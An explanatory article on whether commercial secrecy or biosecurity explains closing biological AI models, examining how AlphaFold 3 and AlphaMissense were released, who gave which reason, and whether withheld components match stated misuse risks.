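# Commercial secrecy and biosecurity as reasons for closing biological AI models

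## What developers withhold and why two motives can explain it

A biological AI model is trained mainly on biological data, such as protein sequences, protein structures or genomes, to predict or design biological molecules. Researchers use these models to study disease and to develop drugs and vaccines. Many developers publish their models in full for anyone to download and run, while others withhold some part. One reason they give is biosecurity, meaning the prevention of deliberate harm with biological agents. But a model that helps design drugs is also worth money to whoever controls it, so a reviewer, editor or funder may have to judge whether biosecurity or commercial interest explains why a model is closed.

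### What protein and genome models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction models compute this shape from the amino acid sequence, which saves slow laboratory work. The best-known example is AlphaFold, from the AI company Google DeepMind.

Protein design models work in the other direction. The user specifies a job, and the model proposes a protein to do it. With AlphaProteo, another Google DeepMind system, the user supplies the structure of a target, such as the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus, and can mark the spot to aim for. The model then outputs the sequence and structure of a new protein, called a binder, that should stick there. Zambaldi, La and colleagues (2024), in *De novo design of high-affinity protein binders with AlphaProteo*, tested designs against eight targets. For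 seven of them, between 9% and 88% of the designs bound, but none bound to the eighth. Drug companies are interested in binders because they can block a virus or a disease-related receptor.

Evo 2 is a genome model trained on about nine trillion DNA letters from all domains of life. It can predict the effects of mutations and write new DNA sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the genomes worked in the laboratory.

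The biosecurity worry is that someone could use the same abilities to cause harm. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that evaluators should look first for capabilities that would help a person create a transmissible agent able to cause a pandemic. Chan and colleagues say nobody has published a case of AI designing a new human pathogen that proved viable, though they think the barriers are getting lower.

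### The four components

A developer can withhold a model's weights, its code, its training data or the details of its method. Each of these matters differently to a competitor than to someone who wants to misuse the model.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and together with the code to run them they make up the finished model. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, point out that anyone who has both can remove built-in safeguards and pass the model on, and that the developer cannot get it back. By withholding the weights, a developer denies competitors a finished product that they could have adapted to their own drug targets without paying for the training. It also prevents misusers from running the model unobserved and training it further on dangerous material.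 Chan and colleagues report an experiment that involved such further training. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, and other researchers then trained the model on 110 such viruses. The altered model showed a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

Training code produces a model, and inference code runs it. Both contain the developer's technical inventions, and a competitor without the code has to work out the design again. A misuser who has the code but not the weights must rebuild the model before running it. An opinion piece in Undark compared this to getting the recipe instead of the cake, because rebuilding the model is slow and expensive but possible. The time and expense depend on whether the training data are also public. If they are, Carter and Butchello note, a skilled user with enough computing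 power can build an equivalent model. A drug company can usually afford that computing more easily than a lone attacker can, so a developer who publishes code and data but withholds the weights gives up considerable commercial advantage but still makes misuse harder.

Much of the training data in this field is public. AlphaProteo, for example, learned from the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of protein structures, and from AlphaFold's predictions. A company's private data may therefore be hard for rivals to replace, especially data that record what molecules do and not just their sequence or shape. Pannu and colleagues identify the shortage of such functional data as a limit on progress. Withholding measurements of how mutations change a dangerous virus would hinder a misuser much more than withholding a collection of antibody structures. Some data are sensitive for both commercial and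 biosecurity reasons. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, found that much pathogen data is already public but that companies hold some of it privately as intellectual property.

Keeping training data secret is different from data exclusion, which means leaving hazardous sequences out of training. The start-up EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences before training its protein model ESM3. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the company's Nick Sofroniew said that this made the model worse at some tasks, such as predicting viral fitness, and therefore less useful to vaccine developers. Exclusion withholds nothing from competitors, who can still train on the public sequences, but it limits what misusers can do with the model, at least until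 they retrain it. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes such filtering as often more expensive to undo than safeguards added after training.

A scientific paper normally explains method details: the architecture, data preparation, training procedure and the choices that turned out to matter. Zambaldi and colleagues present their AlphaProteo report as "focusing solely on experimental validation", and it covers how well the binders work in far more detail than how the model makes them. Withholding the method delays both competitors and technically able people who would misuse such a model.

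That protection is weakening. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to rebuild three biological tools without internet access. For each tool, the agents received the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing it. The code for one tool, a commercially sensitive program for molecular design, has never been published, but all four agents came within about 2% of its score on average, even from the abstract alone. With ProteinMPNN, an open tool that finds an amino-acid sequence for a given protein shape, the best agent averaged 101% of the original's score from the abstract and 109.5% from the full paper. No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. An attempt cost between about $13 and $31 on average.

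Each score measures one narrow kind of performance, and the agents may have remembered some of ProteinMPNN's public code. Every agent also had the original training data, so the results don't show how far one would get if the data were secret. Still, Muthupandiyan and colleagues draw a conclusion that applies to both motives: if an agent can rebuild a closed tool from its published description, the tool loses commercial value and the controls on who may use it become less effective.

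### Forms of release

Developers combine these components in many ways. The most open release is a complete download under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub openly released the new structure prediction model ESMFold2 and the language model behind it (Biohub, 2026). In October the University of Washington announced an open-source protein design model (UW Medicine, *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design*, 2026).

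A developer can also offer the download under a non-commercial licence, which allows academic use and forbids use for profit. This restrains a drug company, which has assets to protect and lawyers to advise it, but does little to stop someone planning a crime unless the developer also checks who is requesting the download.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's machines, and users send queries and receive results through a web page or a programming interface (API). Some APIs let users fine-tune the model with their own data. Hosting lets the developer record what people ask for, refuse requests, and charge for use. It can also widen access, since a biologist who can't program can use a web page but might not be able to run downloaded code. Several developers combine hosting with downloads. EvolutionaryScale offered ESM3 through an API and a smaller version as an open download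 for academic research. Google DeepMind lets academics download the weights of AlphaFold 3 and offers other users a hosted version.

A more restrictive developer may share a model only with chosen partners, or release it in stages. The most restrictive publish only a description. Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, published a 27-page technical report in February 2026 on a system called IsoDDE and released nothing else. The computational biologist Anthony Gitter told the National Academies workshop that some developers skip journals and preprints and post results on their own websites instead.

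Closed release is less common than open release. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools. The surveyors examined 57 leading tools closely and found that 82.5% had at least one open component. Among the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open.

### The suspicion

When a developer withholds a model and cites biosecurity, critics suspect that the company wants to keep a valuable model to itself and knows that other scientists will resent this. If so, biosecurity is a convenient reason to give, because it sounds responsible and outsiders can rarely check it.

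Carter, Wheeler and colleagues interviewed more than 20 experts and found that people in parts of academic protein design, where open code is a strong norm, are suspicious of restrictions. Some interviewees said that keeping a tool closed has advantages for securing intellectual property. People have also suspected commercial motives for closing general AI models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites industry observers who remarked that secrecy began when the models became economically useful. The Undark piece argues instead that if Google DeepMind had truly worried about the biosecurity implications of AlphaFold 3, it should have said so directly.

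Some researchers want restriction for biosecurity rather than commercial reasons. The 2025 paper *Position: Restricted Release of Advanced Biological Models Safeguards Biosecurity* argues that only a small community has a legitimate need for the most capable protein models, and that developers should release the high-risk ones only to trusted researchers and institutions. A developer who accepted that argument would withhold the weights even with no interest in profit.

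Withholding alone does not show which motive a developer has, because commercial secrecy and biosecurity concerns both make it likely. Timing is ambiguous for the same reason. A model that becomes much better at designing functional proteins becomes more valuable to a drug company and, quite possibly, more useful to an attacker, so a developer who closes its models at that point could be responding to either change.

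Both motives appear in Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaProteo generates novel proteins for biology and health research* (2024). The company wrote that it was consulting outside experts on a "phased approach" to sharing the work, to account for biosecurity risks. In the next paragraph, it added that it had been exploring uses in drug design at Isomorphic Labs. These statements are compatible, and both may be sincere, but a company with only one of these interests could have made the same decision about access.

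Other cases fit one motive better than the other. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that the president of the company behind IsoDDE declined to reveal what makes the system work. The article gives no safety reason, but it does report drug-development deals potentially worth billions of pounds. By contrast, Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation restricted access to data and tools from a study of how AI-altered sequences can evade the screening of DNA orders. This material would be of obvious use to an attacker and has no obvious market.

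### Motive as a counterfactual

A developer can have more than one motive for withholding, so asking what it would have done without one of them is more exact than asking for its "real" motive. A motive is sufficient if it would have led to the same withholding without the other. For instance, a commercial motive is sufficient if the developer would have kept the weights private even if the model had been harmless. Each motive may or may not be sufficient, which gives four cases: both are, only the commercial motive is, only the biosecurity motive is, or neither is.

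| Case | Would biosecurity alone have led to the withholding? | Would commerce alone have led to it? | What would have to disappear for the developer to release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity alone sufficient | Yes | No | The biosecurity motive |
| Commerce alone sufficient | No | Yes | The commercial motive |
| Both sufficient | Yes | Yes | Both motives |
| Neither sufficient without the other | No | No | Either motive |

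The strongest suspicion is that a developer cited biosecurity even though only its commercial interests were enough to make it keep the model closed. Even then, the developer may not have lied. People can worry sincerely about misuse, but not enough to give up the benefits of publishing for that reason alone.

If each motive was sufficient on its own, the developer can say that biosecurity required the closure, a critic can say that the model would have stayed closed anyway, and both will be right. They may argue for a long time without disagreeing about any fact. If neither was sufficient, the stated biosecurity reason made a difference, but only in combination with the commercial one. For example, a small company might find a hosted service with user checks worth its running costs only because the service both limits misuse and brings in revenue.

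Carter and Butchello found in their case studies that biosecurity was often one factor among many, along with commercial interests, licences on other people's data and norms about data sharing. One scientist told Carter, Wheeler and colleagues that keeping a tool closed can give biologists time to finish their laboratory experiments before publication. If licences, data-sharing norms or unfinished experiments were reason enough on their own, a developer could have kept a model closed without any biosecurity or commercial motive.

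The test also has to specify which components were withheld, from whom and for how long. Misuse risk might justify checking who downloads the weights, while commercial interest might be why a company refuses them to everyone outside it. ESM3's developer chose separately to remove viral sequences and to keep the larger model behind an API, and the motive for one choice may not explain the other.

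## Who gave which reason: the AlphaFold 3 case

Someone who suspects that a developer is using biosecurity to cover commercial secrecy should first find out who mentioned biosecurity, by listing which components the developer withheld, who gave a reason, and when. The 2024 release of AlphaFold 3 shows why this is useful. Scientists protested that the model was closed, and within a week the editor of the journal that had published it mentioned biosecurity. The developer had already given a commercial reason.

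Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs. The previous version, AlphaFold 2, predicted the shapes of proteins, and anyone could download its code and weights. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and ligands, which are smaller molecules that bind to a protein. Many drugs are ligands, so the new ability had commercial value. On launch day, Fortune (2024) quoted Demis Hassabis, who runs both companies, calling these predictions "incredibly important for drug discovery". According to the trade magazine GEN, Isomorphic Labs said it had already applied the model to its own drug projects and to work with pharmaceutical partners.

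### What the developers withheld in May 2024

Nature published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, by Abramson, Adler and colleagues, on 8 May 2024. The paper lists the training data, all of which came from free public sources. A supplement describes the method at length and includes pseudocode, which sets out the steps of an algorithm for a human reader but which a computer cannot run. The developers withheld the code and the weights.

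They instead offered the AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial use. Each user could run ten predictions a day at first, and soon 20. Users had to pick ligands from a fixed list of common biological molecules, so nobody could enter a candidate drug. Members of the Fraser Lab at the University of California, San Francisco, complained that the list covered only 20 natural metabolites and ions, and that they could not reproduce the figures in the paper.

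The limits affected some scientists much more than others. Roland Dunbrack, a professor at Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, told GEN that a cell biologist interested in one protein interaction could get a result from the server, but that people who develop new methods need to run predictions in bulk. With AlphaFold 2, outside researchers had used the open code to build more convenient servers and to adapt the model to particular kinds of protein. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University pointed out that many people had studied where AlphaFold 2 succeeds and fails, and that they could not do the same for AlphaFold 3 without its weights.

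### The reviewer and the open letter

Nature's editorial policy, as Undark quotes it, requires authors to make their code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications". Dunbrack, one of the paper's peer reviewers, asked for the code repeatedly during the review but never received it. He told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake. GEN reports that Nature then published the revised paper without letting him review it, although he contacted the journal several times.

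Three days after publication, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues set out their objections in an open letter to Nature, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. Dunbrack was one of its ten authors. They argued that reviewers could not do their job without the code, and that ten predictions a day were too few to check the paper's broad claims. One such claim, that the model could predict how proteins bind new drug-like molecules, was impossible to test because the server offered only a fixed list of ligands. They expected that turning the pseudocode into working code would take months, and wrote that even then nobody could be sure of fully validating the published results, because access to the original was so restricted.

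Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies have a right to profit from their inventions. They thought the AlphaFold 3 paper disclosed enough for an announcement on a company website, but objected to giving it the authority of a peer-reviewed article. Their letter did not discuss biosecurity. By the end of May, more than 1,000 people had signed it.

By 14 May, when the letter had more than 500 signatures, Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, and Max Jaderberg, chief AI officer at Isomorphic Labs, had responded on X that they were working on releasing the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student who wrote the Undark piece, welcomed the promise but pointed out that the post did not bind the company and was vague about the details.

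### Three statements about three decisions

In the week after the launch, Google DeepMind and Nature made three statements relevant to why the model was closed. Kohli spoke to Nature reporter Ewen Callaway for the news story *Major AlphaFold upgrade offers boost for drug discovery* (2024). On launch day, Google DeepMind published its own risk assessment, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, by Griffin, Howard and colleagues. Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor-in-chief, responded to the protest in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*.

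| Who | When | Statement | Decision it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushmeet Kohli, Google DeepMind | 8 May 2024 | The company had to balance scientific access against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery" | The developer's decision to restrict access |
| Griffin and colleagues, Google DeepMind | 8 May 2024 | The model "can be safely released" and adds no material risk compared with similar tools | The developer's decision to launch |
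| Magdalena Skipper, Nature | 14 May 2024 | The journal weighs many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity" | The journal's decisions about publishing without open code or data |

Only Kohli gave the developer's reason for restricting access, and that reason was commercial. He was explicit enough that The Decoder (2024) reported it simply as the company's justification. When Nature's reporters covered the later release of the code, they likewise wrote that the company had initially defended the server as a balance between research access and commercial interests (extract reprinted by the website Human Progress). The admission is also credible because it did not help the company's standing with the scientists who were protesting.

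Griffin and colleagues explained why the company thought it could launch the model at all. They described an internal ethics and safety assessment, which the company's Responsibility and Safety Council then reviewed. Over the years of AlphaFold's development, the company had also consulted more than 50 experts in fields from DNA synthesis to national security. The assessors estimated marginal risk, the misuse risk that a release adds to what available tools and data already allow. They compared AlphaFold 3 with existing resources, including other AI tools and the Protein Data Bank, which contains structures from viruses and other pathogens. They also argued that AlphaFold 3 predicts structures and cannot design a new protein, so worries about design tools do not directly apply to it.

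This was a company's assessment of its own product, and Griffin and colleagues published their conclusion without test results or the experts' individual opinions. An outsider could reasonably doubt the conclusion, but it still shows the developer's public position. GEN reported that John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2 and was a senior author of the new paper, similarly said that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risks.

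Griffin and colleagues were less clear about what they meant by "released". They wrote for the launch of the server and did not say whether their conclusion would also hold if anyone could download the weights. They never argued that the model was safe to release only because the weights stayed private, and their comparison with existing tools does not rely on that claim, although a defender of the company could still make it. The closest they came was to list Google's secure infrastructure among their measures, and they described that security as something all Google DeepMind models have.

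Skipper's statement described Nature's general practice. She said that the journal has a policy to help make data and code available on reasonable request but accepts exceptions in some circumstances. Biosecurity was one of the "many different factors" that editors consider. When authors do not release their code, she said, the journal works with them on alternatives such as pseudocode. In the statement, she did not say that AlphaFold 3 was dangerous, that biosecurity decided this case, or that Google DeepMind had asked for an exception on those grounds, though the company might have raised the subject privately with the editors.

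The biosecurity reason therefore came from the journal. It was also weaker than it may have sounded to people waiting for an explanation of this particular paper.

### How the reason gets attached to the wrong party

When people repeat a remark about general practice, they can easily turn it into a reason for a specific decision. In Undark, Johnson wrote that Skipper "appeared to suggest" that biosecurity and ethical concerns were why the paper came out without open code. He added that Google DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as a reason for limiting access. The only relevant statement he found was a line in the press release about consulting 50 experts. The assessment by Griffin and colleagues would have strengthened his point, because in it the company said outright that the added risk was not material. The company had also shown that it was willing to cite safety, as it did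 in 2023 when it withheld parts of a model called AlphaMissense.

By October 2024 the claim had become stronger. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Open or Closed Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center wrote that Nature had justified the decision in an editorial "based on bioterrorism concerns". He found this unconvincing because he expected other scientists to reproduce the model within months. Valencia still attributed the reason to the journal, but he described bioterrorism as the basis of the whole justification, while Skipper had mentioned biosecurity as one factor among many. GEN and Undark, which both quote the editorial, report it as an argument about private-sector research.

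Kohli gave a commercial reason for closing AlphaFold 3 in an interview on launch day. A critic who wrote that Google DeepMind gave biosecurity as the reason would be accusing the company of hiding a motive it had stated publicly. The company could refute the charge by quoting the interview, and the critic's legitimate complaint that nobody could check the paper's results would lose credibility too.

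The mistake would also draw attention away from Nature. Six days before Skipper's statement, Google DeepMind had published its view that the model added no material risk. If biosecurity influenced the decision to publish without code, the journal's editors, not Google DeepMind, would have to explain whether they had seen that assessment and, if so, why they gave biosecurity any weight.

People who favour restriction can make the opposite mistake. If they cite AlphaFold 3 as an example of a company responsibly withholding a dangerous model, they also attribute to the company a reason it did not give. The case does not belong in a count of how often developers use biosecurity as a pretext, even if the motive was entirely commercial.

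### The block on viral sequences

The server did include one measure against misuse. Griffin and colleagues announced that it would block a small number of viral protein sequences, and that they would take steps to avoid blocking legitimate requests. They called the server a "testbed" for this kind of screening. They wanted to learn how to screen requests to future models that might be riskier, and to share the lessons with others working on the problem.

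The company did not give biosecurity as a reason for offering a server instead of a download, although a filter like this requires hosting. It presented the filter as an experiment that the launch made possible, and it had already concluded that AlphaFold 3 was safe to release. It later let academics obtain the weights, which they can use without the filter. This does not fit well with a biosecurity motive, because if the company had considered the filter essential, it would have had reason to keep the weights from academics too.

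The filter also has little to do with scientists' complaints. It covered a few viral sequences, whereas the daily cap applied to every prediction and the fixed list of ligands excluded almost all new drugs. The filter is therefore best recorded as a safety measure, separate from the reasons given for withholding the code and weights.

### The charge of a double standard

Many of the protesters were angrier with Nature than with Google DeepMind. Wankowicz and colleagues wrote that journals apply their written policies on code "inequitably". AlQuraishi told GEN that Nature seemed to expect source code from academics but not from an industrial laboratory, and he worried that this would lower standards of openness across the field. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford University said that companies have no obligation to share the details of their products, but that a paper that skips the usual requirements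 is "an advertisement and at best a white paper".

Nature replied in an editorial on 22 May. Its editors pointed out that the private sector funds most of the world's research and that much of this work never appears in peer-reviewed journals. They thought journals should work with companies to publish more of it, because peer-reviewed publication helps spread knowledge and lets others verify it. They also noted that the journal's policy lets them decide whether authors must release all their code. They called the decision on AlphaFold 3 an "opportunity for conversation".

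The critics were not persuaded. Johnson asked how anyone could verify research without the tools to do so, and suggested that the company could have posted a preprint until it was ready to release everything. James Fraser, who co-wrote the letter, rejected the idea that companies will stop publishing if journals hold them to the ordinary rules. He argued that companies want Nature's "stamp" of approval, and that the editorial showed how easily corporate interests can influence it.

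Later events give each side some support. The developers promised the weights within a week of publishing the paper, which suggests that the editors could have obtained a similar commitment before publication if they had insisted. But Isomorphic Labs did not publish its next major system, IsoDDE, in a journal at all, and AlQuraishi told Scientific American that "we know nothing of the details". With AlphaFold 3, scientists at least had pseudocode to work from. One Retraction Watch reader had commented at the time that it was better for companies to publish with restrictions than to keep their advances to themselves.

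Whether Nature applied a double standard also depends on why it made the exception. Letting authors withhold dangerous code treats universities and companies alike if editors apply the rule to both, but relaxing the requirements to attract papers from companies favours companies. Skipper's remark pointed towards the biosecurity reason, while the editorial, as GEN and Undark report it, argued for the commercial one. If commercial considerations decided the matter, the critics described Nature's practice correctly, and the remaining dispute is whether the benefits of publishing such papers justify it.

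### The November release and the terms in late 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold v3.0.2*, a page listing the model's software releases, dates the first release to 11 November, almost exactly six months after the promise. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), a note that Nature attached to the original paper on 27 November, confirmed that readers could now obtain the inference code. The code allowed scientists to model proteins together with potential drugs, which the server had prevented.

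The release was still partial. Anyone could download the code, but the licence prohibited commercial use. Only academics could get the weights, and they had to request them. VentureBeat described the arrangement as a middle path between open science and commercial interests.

Since then the code has become more open, but control of the weights has stayed much the same. The current repository, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, contains only inference code, released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. A company can therefore study and adapt the code, but it cannot use Google DeepMind's weights and would have to train its own. Independent groups have been building alternatives, including OpenFold, whose preview version companies may use freely.

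| Component | May 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld | Non-commercial users can request them |
| Code to run the model | Withheld | Public, with commercial use allowed |
| Code to train the model | Withheld | Not in the public repository |
| Training data | Public sources | Public sources |
| Method | Description and pseudocode | Description and pseudocode |
| Server | Non-commercial, 10 predictions a day, listed ligands | Non-commercial, 30 predictions a day, listed ligands |

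Applicants for the weights fill in a Google DeepMind form with their name, country, organisational email address and a web page that confirms the organisation exists. The company aims to respond within two or three working days and grants access at its "sole discretion". Sharing is tightly restricted. The University of Hong Kong, for example, tells its researchers in a guide that each must request and use a personal copy.

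The main conditions on the form protect the developers' commercial position. Applicants must belong to a non-commercial organisation, and they may not use the weights or predictions for commercial work, or use the predictions to train a similar model. Each copy of the weights contains an identifier that links it to the person who requested it, so that the company can investigate violations. The identifier could help trace someone who misused the model as well as someone who passed it to a drug company. But the application, which establishes where a person works, has no questions about what they plan to study or whether they have any training in handling dangerous biology.

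The server's terms follow the same pattern. *AlphaFold Server*, part of a training course from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), says users may not put the server's predictions into docking or screening tools, which researchers use to search for molecules that bind to a target. The course attributes the server's limitations to the licence terms, and it attributes the cap on the size of each job to the computing that large structures require. Cost may also explain part of the daily limit, since Google provides the service free.

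Google's request form still lists the older, non-commercial licence for the code, while its repository lists Apache 2.0. Anyone who records the terms for a review or a funding decision should note the source page and the date.

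## Does the withholding fit the misuse risk?

Google DeepMind gave a commercial reason for closing AlphaFold 3, so it left no biosecurity claim of its own to test. About eight months earlier it had withheld part of another model, AlphaMissense, and that time it did cite safety. When a developer gives such a reason, a reviewer can check whether the restriction would do anything about the danger. That takes three questions, in this order:

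1. Is there a specific hazard? The developer should be able to name something harmful that a person could do with the model.
2. Would release add marginal risk? The harmful task has to become easier than it already is with the tools and data that people can get elsewhere.
3. Does the withheld part carry that risk? Keeping it back should make the harmful use harder, and releasing the other parts should not make it much easier.

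Asking the questions in this order saves work, because a developer who cannot name a hazard has nothing to compare with existing tools. If every answer is yes, the withholding is a sensible precaution, although a company could still have withheld the same part for commercial reasons. A reviewer learns more from a no, because if a restriction does nothing about the stated hazard, the developer either misjudged the hazard or had another reason for the restriction.

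### What Google DeepMind kept back from AlphaMissense

A missense variant is a one-letter change in DNA that swaps one amino acid in a protein for another. Most do little or no harm, but some cause diseases such as sickle-cell anaemia. When Google DeepMind published AlphaMissense in September 2023, experts had classified only about 2% of the missense variants seen in people. The model scores each variant between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to cause disease. Its developers started from AlphaFold and trained it further on variants from humans and closely related primates, treating common variants as harmless and never-observed variants as harmful. According to Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023), the model could sort 89% of the 71 million possible human variants into likely harmful or likely harmless.

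Google DeepMind published these predictions and the model's code. The code repository, *AlphaMissense*, contains the model's design, the formulas that guided its training and the program that prepares its input data. The trained weights are the only thing the company lists there as not provided. Nobody can make new predictions with the code alone, so the company offers it as a reference for understanding how the model works.

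The developers wrote in the scientific paper, as quoted by Undark, that they had withheld parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". MIT Technology Review reported a more specific concern at the time, that people might use the model on non-human proteins. It also reported that an unnamed outside expert called the restriction an effort to stop others from deploying the model. Google DeepMind denied this and said that an outside biosafety expert had reviewed the decision. Undark adds that the company's responsible AI team had also assessed it.

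Google had invested in the critic's companies. The critic therefore had something to lose by accusing it of bad faith, which makes the accusation more believable, but might also have wanted the weights for their own work. The biosafety reviewer was also anonymous, so outsiders cannot ask what the reviewer saw, or whether the reviewer recommended withholding the weights or only agreed to a decision the company had already made. Since neither expert's word can settle the matter, it is better to look at the restriction itself.

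### Is there a specific hazard?

"Non-human proteins" is a broad category that includes the proteins of crops, laboratory mice and baker's yeast, which few people would worry about. The company presumably had viruses and other pathogens in mind. A tool that predicts what a mutation does to a protein might help someone alter a pathogen, much as the retrained version of Evo 2 might.

The misuse risk from AlphaMissense is plausible, but readers have to work out most of it themselves. How well the model would perform on pathogens is also uncertain. It learned from variants that humans and other primates carry, and its scores estimate whether a variant causes disease in a person. Viruses evolve under different pressures, and an attacker would care about more than whether a mutation damages a protein. The developer could have made its concern more credible by naming the group of proteins that worried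 it and saying whether it had tried the model on them.

### Does release add marginal risk?

Other programs could already predict the effects of mutations in 2023. When Google DeepMind compared AlphaMissense with several of them, AlphaMissense was better at classifying variants in ClinVar, a public archive of human variants and diseases, and at predicting laboratory measurements for 25 proteins. Its average correlation with those measurements was close to 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

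If AlphaMissense was only somewhat better than tools anyone could download, releasing its weights would have given a misuser only that improvement. The company's comparison was about medical usefulness, and the announcement has no equivalent for pathogens. The developers could have compared AlphaMissense with the best open tool using the many published laboratory measurements of mutations in viral proteins. A large gap would have supported the decision to withhold, while a small one would have suggested that the weights were no more dangerous than what was already public.

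Griffin and colleagues at least compared AlphaFold 3 with other available tools. For AlphaMissense, the second question has no public answer.

Any answer would also go out of date. The marginal risk of releasing a model falls when other developers release similar tools, so a restriction that was justified in September 2023 may not be justified three years later. Evo 2, which outside researchers can retrain, is one such tool. The AlphaMissense repository, which the company has archived and no longer maintains, gives no date or condition for reconsidering the decision to withhold the weights.

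### Does the withheld part carry the risk?

The company's decision looks better here, because it withheld the weights, which allowed the use it was worried about, and released only a table of predictions, which did not. The table covers all 216 million possible single amino acid changes in more than 19,000 human proteins, but it contains nothing about viruses or bacteria. To score a protein that is not in the table, a user needs the weights.

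| Component | September 2023 | Late 2026 | Would it let someone score a pathogen's proteins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld | Yes |
| Model code and data pipeline | Public | Public | Only after training a new model |
| Predictions for human proteins | Public, for non-commercial use | Public, for any use | No |

The weights also have commercial uses. A biotechnology company might want to score proteins it has engineered, which are not in the table either. Because the weights matter for both misuse and commerce, the fact that withholding them fits the misuse risk shows that the safety reason could be true, but not that it was the developer's main reason.

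The launch included a second restriction that the safety reason does not explain. In *File descriptions*, the notes released with the original dataset, the company limited use of the predictions to non-commercial research. A table of human variants is no more dangerous at a drug company than at a university. Researchers could email the company for further predictions, and the only condition it stated was again that the use be non-commercial. Staff could have screened the emails for dangerous requests, but the company did not list screening as a condition.

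This restriction is easy to miss today because Google DeepMind has changed its 2023 announcement, which now describes the predictions as freely available for commercial use. According to a note at the bottom, the company lifted the non-commercial restriction on 13 March 2024. Anyone judging an older release should look for such notes or archived copies before concluding what the terms were at the time.

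The company gave up commercial control of the predictions after about six months but kept the weights closed. That suggests it had separate reasons for the two restrictions, which somewhat supports its safety explanation. The support is limited, because a company might also, for commercial reasons alone, give away a fixed table and keep the more valuable model that produced it.

### What the company has released since

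AlphaMissense's weights are still unavailable, but its predictions for human variants are now part of several databases that geneticists use every day, as EMBL-EBI's *AlphaMissense data integrated into Ensembl, UniProt, DECIPHER and AlphaFold DB* describes.

Google DeepMind took a different approach with a later model, AlphaGenome, which predicts how changes in DNA affect biological processes such as when and where genes switch on. The *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) allows universities and other non-commercial organisations to use the weights free of charge, modify them and share them with one another. They may not use the weights on behalf of a company, and they may train other models with them only in the ways the terms permit. The terms also forbid using the model to facilitate "dangerous, illegal or malicious activities". A university will probably respect that clause,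 but a person planning an attack would not, so the terms protect the company's commercial position much better than they protect the public.

The developer gave academics access to AlphaGenome but excluded commercial users, and it did much the same with the AlphaFold 3 weights. Academics cannot get the AlphaMissense weights on any terms. If the company had only wanted to keep rivals from profiting, a non-commercial licence would have achieved much of that and annoyed fewer scientists, so the stricter treatment is a modest sign that it had some other concern. The difference could also be an accident of timing, since AlphaMissense came out before the protests over AlphaFold 3, and the company may have moved on to newer models without revisiting the decision.

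AlphaMissense now contributes to a resource that Google DeepMind plans to open to commercial users. The company's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) announced predictions for all nine billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome, each with an overall score that combines the results of AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense. Academics can use the Atlas free through a website. The company said in September 2026 that commercial use would soon follow through Google Cloud, where companies can already use the basic AlphaGenome model. The Atlas covers only the human genome, so it does not offer the use that the company said it feared. But the company now has a clearer commercial interest in AlphaMissense than it had in 2023, and reviewers should consider that when they ask why the weights are closed today.

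### The dispute over added risk

Like many biological AI models, AlphaMissense lacks a good measurement of its marginal risk. Experts disagree about how much risk these models add, and most people who assess it have some stake in the answer.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the research and found much of it speculative or weak in its methods. They concluded that current biological tools did not pose an immediate risk. Chan and colleagues, who think the barriers are getting lower, take the other side, as does the position paper on restricted release.

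Part of this disagreement is about which facts matter more. Sceptics can point out that no one has published an AI-designed human pathogen, and that making one would require laboratory skill and materials. Those more worried can point to the working bacteriophage genomes. They may also argue that, because release is permanent, a developer has to consider what people will be able to do with the weights in several years. Both camps could accept all of these facts, conclude that the risk is low today and growing, and still disagree about whether a developer should act now.

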